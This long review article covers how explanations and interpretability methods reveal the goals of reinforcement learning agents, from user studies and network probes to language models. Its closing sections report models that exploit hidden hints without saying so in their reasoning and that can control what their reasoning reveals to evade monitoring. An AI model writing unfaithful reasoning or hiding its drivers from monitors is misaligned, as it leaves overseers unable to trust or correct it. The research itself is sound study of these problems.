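To measure how much explanations contribute, researchers could give two teams the same faulty agents and equal time. Both teams could modify the environment, but only one could read the policies. The researchers would then count the faults each team found and test the repaired agents in situations neither team had seen. Delfosse and colleagues had both a readable tree and modified games, so their success in Pong doesn't show how much longer the search would have taken without the tree.

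## Whether people can tell an agent's goal from an explanation

The researchers who noticed the Pong agent's fault had designed the agent and knew how to read its tree. Other people may learn much less from an explanation. Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people online and asked them to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man.

### A test with four goals

Each agent played the same game but trained on a different reward:

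| Goal | Reward in training |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each pill and 1 for each ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The last goal makes no sense for a human player. Towers and colleagues included it because people who debug agents need to recognise irrational behaviour too.

In each question, participants saw one moment from a game and one explanation of the agent's decision at that moment, then picked the agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions for each of the four kinds of explanation. One kind was a video of what the agent had done from a similar position in training. Another summarized, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. The other two covered only the next action, with either a sentence describing it or a SARFA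 saliency map highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced it.

The table counts an answer as confident if the participant chose "confident" or "very confident". Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident answers | Correct among confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Summary of expected reward | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
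| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

If 100 people guessed, about five would get at least three of four questions right. Forty-four participants did so with the videos, nine with the reward summaries, eight with the descriptions and five with the saliency maps. Over all 16 questions, the best participant got nine right and the worst got one.

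Accuracy also depended on the goal. With videos, participants identified the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that ate pills and ghosts about as often as they identified it correctly, probably because an agent looking for pills also eats the dots in its way.

With reward summaries, participants correctly identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, and their accuracy for the other goals was close to chance. Only the agent whose goal was to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs without understanding how it played. To tell the other goals apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency shown.

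Participants who read descriptions of the agent's next action correctly identified survival as its goal 46.5% of the time, but much of this accuracy may come from a preference for that answer. Across all goals, they chose survival in 36% of their answers about these descriptions. Somebody who ignored the descriptions and chose survival that often would get 36% of the survival questions right.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, participants most often thought the agent trained to lose a life was eating dots. Viewers have to guess why the highlighted parts matter, and they may expect different features to matter for a given goal.

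### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' confidence was a reasonable guide to their accuracy only with the videos. For those, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. This excludes five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct. With descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time.

Participants' ratings were also a poor guide to which explanations helped them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 for the videos and 3.50 for the descriptions, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They gave the reward summaries the lowest rating, 3.01, even though they answered more accurately with them than with the descriptions. A developer who chose between the summaries and the descriptions based on these ratings would pick the less useful method.

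Participants who took longer overall were slightly more accurate (correlation 0.325). Correct answers about the descriptions also took longer than wrong ones (p = 0.029), but this was the only significant result in four such tests, so it could be due to chance.

According to Towers and colleagues, people in two earlier studies also performed poorly despite high confidence. Septon and colleagues asked people which of two agents they preferred. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), participants used counterfactual states to pick the two sources of reward that mattered most to a Pac-Man agent.

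### What the Ms. Pac-Man test leaves out

Participants chose from a list that always included the right answer, because the researchers had trained an agent for each goal on it, so nobody had to discover an unexpected goal. The designers of CoinRun would have put "reach the coin" on such a list, but they might not have thought of "go right". Discovering an unlisted goal is probably harder than recognising a listed one, so the low scores are discouraging for anyone who hopes to find misaligned goals from explanations.

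In another respect, the test was harder than real debugging, because participants saw one explanation of one moment, while a developer could study many explanations of the same agent. Combining many answers would help with the videos, since a weak clue becomes stronger when it recurs. With the saliency maps it could make things worse, because a majority vote would pick the wrong goal every time.

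The study also had no group that answered without an explanation. The videos were recordings of the agent's behaviour, so people might have done just as well by watching the agent play. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, and the agents sometimes did poorly at their own goals. Towers and colleagues say they would improve the descriptions and add attention checks if they repeated the survey.

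### Finding a planted fault

Olson and colleagues got much better results in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two Space Invaders agents with almost equal scores, but hid one agent's ship from it. Sixty people without machine learning expertise watched a video of each agent and tried to pick the one with a faulty sensor.

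Participants then studied 20 screenshots, each next to a counterfactual state in which the agent would have acted differently. Half the participants saw counterfactual states made by a generative network. The others saw real screens that a program had picked as the closest matches from 25 million recorded steps. For each pair, participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to use. They then saw a chart totalling their ticks and answered the original question again.

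| Counterfactual states | Correct agent after videos | Correct agent after explanations | Exact fault after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real screens | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody identified the exact fault from the videos alone. Someone guessing both the agent and the fault at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

Both groups had the chart and a second chance to answer, so neither the chart nor the second chance can explain the rise to 90%. The drop to 47% with real screens could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but participants who saw those screens often found the explanations confusing. The real screens often differed from the original in too many ways, although they contained no errors. The generated screens were less realistic, but they never moved the flawed agent's ship, which was the clue participants needed.

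This is good evidence that explanations can help non-experts find a missing input, but it is not evidence that explanations can help them find a wrong goal, because participants knew that one agent had a faulty sensor and chose the fault from a list of four objects.

### Judging an agent with a distorted reward

Sequeira and Gervasio came closer to testing goals in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across logs on a river to reach a lily pad. One agent played well. Another saw cars from further away and crossed the road more cautiously. The third was penalized twice as much for dying in the river as it was rewarded for reaching a lily pad, so it avoided the river and was usually killed by a car.

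The researchers showed 82 people clips of all three agents, telling them only that they were watching three different players. They analysed the answers of 77 and compared 11 ways of choosing the clips, such as picking common situations, rare ones or a mixture. Participants judged where each player spent its time, where it needed practice and how good it was overall.

None of the methods for choosing clips gave people an accurate picture of every agent. If the clips showed only rare or unfavourable moments, all three agents could seem equally bad. Mixing common and rare moments generally worked better, but including every kind of clip seemed to confuse people.

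With all 11 kinds of summary, participants' ratings of the river-avoiding agent's overall ability were far from its actual performance, although many summaries let them rank the three agents fairly accurately. Participants also tended to think the river-avoiding agent needed practice everywhere, but its main problem was that it would not jump onto the logs.

Asking where the agent needed practice was an awkward way to test whether people noticed this fault, because the agent was avoiding a penalty that its designers had set too high. Sequeira and Gervasio checked the answers against where each agent died. Cars usually killed this agent before it reached the river, so a participant who correctly said that it needed practice on the river would not have matched that measure. To test whether people recognise a distorted goal, researchers need to ask about the goal directly.

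### Choosing what to look at

The Frogger participants had to rely on clips someone else had chosen. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for clips themselves. A user might ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4, and the program finds matches in a library of the agent's past behaviour.

To test this, the researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning knew that the car was trying to collide and looked for the trigger. Eight used the search tool, and five watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (the exact trigger).

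| Tool | Average score of initial guesses | Average score of final answers | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tool | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of them rejected the correct trigger for a broader answer. They complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas. The students with the search tool could look for cases that would prove them wrong, such as the car being above another car in a different lane.

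The advantage is uncertain with so few students, and the scoring exaggerates the HIGHLIGHTS group's decline. At first, a student could list several guesses and get 2 points if one of them was the exact trigger. The final answer had to be a single guess, which scored 3 points if it was exact and at most 1 otherwise.

Amitai and colleagues judged that six of the eight students with the search tool adjusted their confidence sensibly based on what they saw. One of the other two became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. Four of the five students given HIGHLIGHTS also adjusted sensibly, so it isn't clear that searching makes people better judges of their own answers.

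Searching recordings of an agent can't turn up situations that aren't in them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to create new recordings. A second policy takes over partway through a run, moves the agent somewhere it rarely goes, and then lets the agent continue. The resulting clips show how the agent behaves from unfamiliar positions that it could actually reach.

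In their study, people watched ten clips of an agent in a small grid of rooms. Some saw clips from these unfamiliar positions, some saw random clips, and some saw clips of moments when the agent was most certain what to do. The agent then started in a different room, and participants had to pick its path from three options and predict whether it would reach the goal. The clips from unfamiliar positions led to better scores than the other two kinds on only one of the two tasks.

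The method would not reveal the wrong goal in the five-cell row, because the second policy moves the agent but leaves the coin in cell 5.

### Why the results depend on the task

People did best when the explanation directly showed what they needed to find, such as a ship that never moved. In the Ms. Pac-Man test, they had to infer the agent's aim for the whole game from one moment. A description of the next action often isn't enough for this, because an agent might turn left to eat a dot, chase a ghost or escape from one.

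Explanations can help people predict an agent's behaviour, but that doesn't imply that people can identify its goal. In Madumal and colleagues' StarCraft II study, short causal explanations helped people predict the next action. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that participants answered significantly more prediction questions about teams of agents with its explanations than with a baseline method. But a person can predict that the CoinRun agent will go right in every training level while believing that its goal is to reach the coin.

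Experts might be better than the public at telling an agent's goal from an explanation, but the evidence is limited. In *CausalXRL* (2026), domain experts found causal explanations useful for interpreting agents' strategies, but there were too few experts for a statistical comparison.

Explanations can also help people correct a goal without having to identify it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns a reward function from people's demonstrations. Someone might show it how to carry a cup of coffee while paying little attention to a nearby laptop. In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

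P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature of the demonstration, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies widely, the product βᵢθᵢ is probably close to 0. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

The program therefore looks for features that vary more than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It produces a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after these explanations than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The method resembles Mahmud and colleagues' approach of correcting a learned reward through explanations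 and has the same limits, but Merker and colleagues tested theirs with people.

### Testing explanations through repairs

The benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026 would test explanations by how well a language model can use them to repair broken agents. The model receives the source code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly, changing its questions as it learns more. The benchmark calculates a repair score:

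score = (repaired − broken) / (clean − broken)

Each term is an agent's performance, and "clean" refers to an agent that never had the fault. If the clean agent scores 50 points, the broken one 10 and the repaired one 34, the repair score is (34 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.6. The main score is limited to between 0 and 1, but Rachum and colleagues would also report it without these limits to show when a repair made the agent worse.

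The baseline would be to give the language model the same broken agent without any explanation method. This is essential because the model might fix the fault just by reading the code. If it scores 0.5 without explanations and 0.6 with reward decomposition, the method accounts for only the difference of 0.1. Neither the Ms. Pac-Man test nor the comparison of search tools and clips had a baseline like this.

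In another comparison, the model gets a plain description of the fault. If it still can't fully repair the agent, the remaining difficulty is probably engineering. Rachum and colleagues plan to repeat every combination of fault and method at least six times, because reinforcement learning results vary greatly between runs.

They predict that no single ranking of methods will hold for every fault, and that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They cite audits of language models in which tools that worked well by themselves failed to help an investigator. The confusion over real screens in Space Invaders also makes this prediction plausible. No results appear to have been published as of early October 2026.

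Good results on the benchmark might not apply to people, because a language model may get more from a table of numbers than from a highlighted image and may recognise common bugs from its training data. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking the results against interviews with about 12 people. For now, they treat the benchmark as a filter, assuming that a method that doesn't help the model is unlikely to help a person.

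A high repair score would not show that the agent has the right goal, either. If the benchmark tested a repaired CoinRun agent only on levels with the coin at the right end, an agent that just goes right could get a perfect score. Rachum and colleagues do include agents that fail when conditions change, such as the cooling agent trained in summer and used in winter. A repair to one of these agents has to work in the new conditions, but it could still leave the agent pursuing a proxy that would fail in others.

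## Searching for goals and plans inside the network

Some researchers look for an agent's goal inside its network instead of inferring it from behaviour. This approach is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. XRL can then also use as evidence the numbers that the network calculates between receiving an image and choosing an action. Researchers can change those numbers and see whether the agent acts differently.

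### Probes and interventions

These numbers are the network's activations. Its parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every input. In a network that processes images, the activations are usually arranged in channels, which are grids with one number for each part of the image.

A probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict a fact from the activations, such as which cell the coin is in. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score and picks the answer with the highest one. The score is

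p · h = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

where h is the list of activations and p is the probe's list of weights for that answer. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it is unlikely to work out the answer by itself.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it. Suppose a network receives a picture of the five-cell row and has learned to go right. Its early layers may pass on most of the picture, so a probe could find the coin from the activations even though the coin has no effect on the agent's moves.

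To test whether the agent uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different answer. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises an answer's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

Here ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the activations are 1 and 2 and the weights are 2 and 1, the score is 4. To raise it to 9, the formula adds (9 − 4)/5 = 1 times the weights to the activations, which makes them 3 and 3. If the probe now places the coin in cell 1 and the agent still goes right, the agent probably doesn't use the coin's position, at least in the form the probe found.

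A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to read the goal's approximate position on a grid from the activations of a model navigating it. Changing activations in one layer had no effect on the model's actions, but changing them in every layer at once did. A successful intervention can also mislead, because a large enough change may alter the model's actions just by disrupting the network. Researchers therefore compare its effect with that of random changes of the same size.

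### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) analyzed the network of an agent they had trained on CoinRun. They combined the channels in one layer into a few features and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's value estimate. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

These features helped explain the network's mistakes. In one case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, the agent hit a buzzsaw that a moving enemy had hidden from view. The network had no memory, so it chose its jump as if the buzzsaw were not there.

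The researchers then edited the network's parameters to blind it to particular objects, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels in which each kind of object caused the agent to fail.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
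| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

The edits mostly affected how the agent handled the intended object, which is good evidence that the researchers had labelled the features correctly. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail in 32.20% of levels. Buzzsaws caused far fewer failures for the agent edited to be blind to them, so it must have had another way to detect them. Further edits could not remove more than about half of its ability to see buzzsaws without harming its other skills.

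Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could read these features only because the game levels used in training varied so much. Their diversity hypothesis is that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the features they could recognise in the network were of objects. To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 game levels, and two researchers judged how many features made sense. On average they accepted 20% of the features in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and for one network, one researcher accepted 52.5% of the features while the other accepted 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

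If it is right, the narrow training that makes proxies more likely would also make the resulting network harder to read, so wrong goals would be harder to find by looking inside it.

The coin feature also doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins. The coin was always at the end of the level, so seeing it was a sign that the agent was about to succeed, whichever goal it had. The critic could use the coin to predict reward while the policy ran to the right.

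### A maze agent with two destinations

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a case in which the rival goals do lead to different behavior. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

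The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. They call the point where the two routes separate the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese.

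The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Nearby cheese therefore seems to attract the agent even when walls make the route long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, but the predictions fit equally well with a single rule that weighs the closeness of the cheese against a general tendency to head for the corner.

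About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 activations. The researchers looked at mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which the activations followed the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases. If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly through the cheese's location.

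One experiment set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the part of the maze matching that activation's position in its channel. It didn't work for every location, and it worked less well far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure how well the edits worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. They used the geometric mean, which for a path of n steps is

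(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 of taking each correct step, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it might wander off and come back. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

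The edits seem to change where the network places the cheese, not how strongly the agent seeks it. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Mini and colleagues had more success weakening the agent's pursuit of cheese. They recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted this difference from the activations while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely.

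They made a similar edit for the corner. Adding it made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. A developer would need the subtraction to work in order to repair this agent. The 11 channels relate to the intended goal, and the researchers did not find the mechanism that sends the agent to the corner.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Other researchers have looked for whole plans, which are more complex than a destination, in networks that play Sokoban. In this puzzle, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network they studied has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move. It has no built-in simulator of the game, but it solves more puzzles when it gets a few extra time steps before its first move, which suggests that it plans.

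In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction (if any) from which the agent would next enter it and the direction (if any) in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but it did far better than a similar probe that used the board itself. The activations therefore contained information about the agent's future moves that the similar probe could not extract from the board.

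Across the whole board, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard algorithm that looks for a path from both ends.

They then tested whether the agent acted on the plans. They used levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

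| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe weights | Agent's own route: random weights | Route of a box: probe weights | Route of a box: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights also worked fairly often, perhaps because any disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Without this comparison, a success rate of 56.2% would look more convincing. The researchers also used simple levels that they had built for the experiment.

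In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a network of the same design on difficult standard levels. They measured how well each probe predicted the future, using a score out of 100 that drops with both misses and false alarms. They also measured how often an intervention changed the agent's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|
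| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but interventions based on it rarely worked. An explanation such as "the agent is going for this box" would usually be right about what happens next without identifying the cause.

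Some interventions on box directions failed because the agent often wouldn't push a box against a wall if it would later need to get the box away from that wall. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an intervention as successful if it could produce at least one alternative push that didn't trap the box.

The probes also helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 in reward with every step. While the agent circled, the plan that the probe read from the network improved about 60% faster than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent apparently walks in circles to get more time to compute before a push that it can't undo. A developer who only watched the agent might have mistaken the habit for a fault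 and tried to train it away.

### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from the network's channels. In one channel, for example, a high activation at a square means a box on that square will move right. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's memory and identified 59 as path channels, which together hold the planned routes of the boxes and the agent.

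To check this, they erased what these channels carried over from one time step to the next, and the agent's puzzle solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's action by editing the path channels. This worked in 86.3% of cases for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the best results with probes. They conclude that the probes had found a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. This conclusion seems fair for agent movements but too harsh for box movements, where the probes did almost as well.

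The researchers then worked out from the parameters how the network builds a plan. It starts short paths next to boxes and targets, and extends them a square or so at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths for the same box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Unlike a saliency map, which covers one screen, this kind of explanation covers every input. It also let the researchers predict the effect of a change. They multiplied the parameters that extend paths by 1.4, and the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board after training only on 10-by-10 boards.

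### Whether the Sokoban network is a learned optimizer

The two papers led by Taufeeque reach different conclusions about whether this network is a learned optimizer. A learned optimizer would have to search for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan but found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing the values of several plans. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the strength of a path is such a value. Targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network selects the strongest one, so they claim to have found a learned optimizer.

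They also compare the network's objective with the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but a path's strength doesn't depend on its length. The agent still tends to take short routes, because all paths grow at about the same speed and the shortest usually connects first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. If they are right that the network is an optimizer, it is slightly misaligned, although the difference does little harm in ordinary puzzles.

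Whether the label fits depends on how strictly one reads "objective". The network builds alternative paths and rejects blocked ones, which is much closer to search than a fixed habit of running right. But a path's strength applies only to one route on one board, and the evidence does not show a separate representation of "all boxes on targets" that the network could use to score any plan.

The dispute matters in practice because finding the represented objective would not be enough to predict the agent's choices. Part of what looks like the agent's goal is in the way it searches. Someone who read only the path strengths would conclude that the agent is indifferent to route length, but it nearly always prefers the shorter route.

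### From a representation to a goal

A network can represent something and act on it without having it as a goal. The CoinRun agent represents buzzsaws, and editing that representation changes how it plays, but the agent is trying to avoid them. An agent could likewise use the coin as a landmark for the end of the level. To identify a goal, researchers need to know that the representation affects the agent's behavior and whether the agent seeks the thing represented, avoids it, or uses it in some other way.

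A plan is also narrower than a goal. The routes in the Sokoban network show how the agent plans to solve one puzzle, but several goals could produce the same routes. Every target in training has the same colour, so the plans don't show whether the goal involves targets or squares of that colour, the same ambiguity as with the agent trained on red doors.

An agent that clearly seeks a destination in some situations may not seek it in others. The maze agent's network represents the cheese, and the agent often goes to it, but in other mazes it goes to the corner. To claim that an agent will always pursue a goal, researchers would have to show that no other mechanism takes over in new situations. This is difficult when networks contain duplicate mechanisms and unexplained parts. The blinded CoinRun agent could still detect buzzsaws, the maze network had further ways to track cheese, and the detailed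 account of the Sokoban network leaves 21 of its 96 channels unlabeled.

Recent work tries to make the criteria for a goal more precise. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning. In the maze network, the form is a bright spot on a grid, and the meaning could be "cheese" or something broader. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) require an internal goal to exist before the action, to allow different means of reaching it, and to last while the agent carries it out. They tested the last condition only over time, not against obstacles, and note that language models of the size they studied do not reliably keep to a goal when they meet obstacles.

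Other studies from 2026 show how easily a plausible interpretation can be wrong. *Prism* (2026) examines agents that choose their moves in a board game through a small set of learned concepts. Replacing the current concept changed the move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials, so the concepts affected the agent's choices. But disabling the concept that one agent used most often, in 33.0% of positions, lowered its win rate by only 9.4%, while disabling another, which it used in 15.4% of positions, lowered the win rate by 48.2%. Judging importance by frequency would therefore have identified the wrong concept. Brown and Young's model of their maze agents relies on a few hidden variables, but the agents' networks may not contain similar variables.

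Evidence from inside a network can still answer questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether an agent has the wrong goal or is mistaken about its surroundings. The Pong experiments could not distinguish between these two explanations. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the map of the grid that their agent seemed to be using. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the agent was often heading for the goal but was wrong about where the goal was or where it was itself. However, the maps were blurred, so some of these moves could have fitted them by chance.

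All of these networks are small or perform simple tasks. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Mini and colleagues also chose the maze network because they already knew it misgeneralized. A harder test would be to give researchers that network and only the mazes it trained on, then ask where the agent would go if somebody moved the cheese. Based on the 11 channels, they would probably answer "to the cheese", which would be wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes where the agent had to choose.

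## Explanations of language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a maze agent, a language model can explain itself in words. It is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Someone who wants to know its goal can ask it, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. How reliable that text is depends partly on how training shaped it.

### How reward shapes a language model

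Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to change what it writes. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives every possible token a probability. Brown and Young list two kinds of reinforcement learning among the training stages of leading models. In one, people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In the other, a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution.

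According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements in models increasingly come from stages of training after the first. Models have also improved by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, especially on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

One common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several responses to the same question and scores each one against the others:

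A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four responses and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response a score of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. In the basic version of the method, training applies each response's score to every token in it. If the answer is right, a false step in the reasoning is therefore reinforced as strongly as the step that produced the answer.

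### Why methods for small agents do not carry over

A saliency map for an Atari agent explains one move. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 language models whose median reasoning lengths ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. If each token is treated as an action, explaining a typical response would take hundreds or thousands of maps, many of them for words such as "the". There is also no obvious equivalent for words of blurring part of an image. Deleting a word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, much as covering part of an image with a grey square adds something new to it.

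Decision trees need a short list of meaningful inputs, which ordinary text lacks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Reward decomposition needs Q-values, but GRPO compares responses instead of estimating values, so there may be no Q-values to decompose.

It is also harder to find an equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun for a language model. A model rewarded for correct answers might learn to find the correct answer, to find an answer that the checking program accepts, or to give the answer the user seems to expect. These goals lead to the same behaviour on most questions, so a tester has to think of questions where they would lead to different answers.

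### Written reasoning as an explanation

Written reasoning differs from most post-hoc explanations because the model writes it before the answer, and the answer can depend on it. It can still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens, each of which needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
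|---|---|
| The model has already settled on an answer and writes a justification | Add something to the question that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra tokens for its computation, but the words don't describe that computation | Alter or remove steps, and check whether the answer gets worse as expected |
| The exact choice of words carries information that readers don't notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether performance drops |

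*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore probably a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the question is hard than when it is easy. It may become a less useful guide as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Some recent models are also better at controlling what their reasoning reveals, which could help them evade monitoring.

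### Tests with misleading hints

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models acknowledged the hints that influenced their answers. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A developer reading their reasoning would have thought the models were working out the answers, when training had taught them to look for hints.

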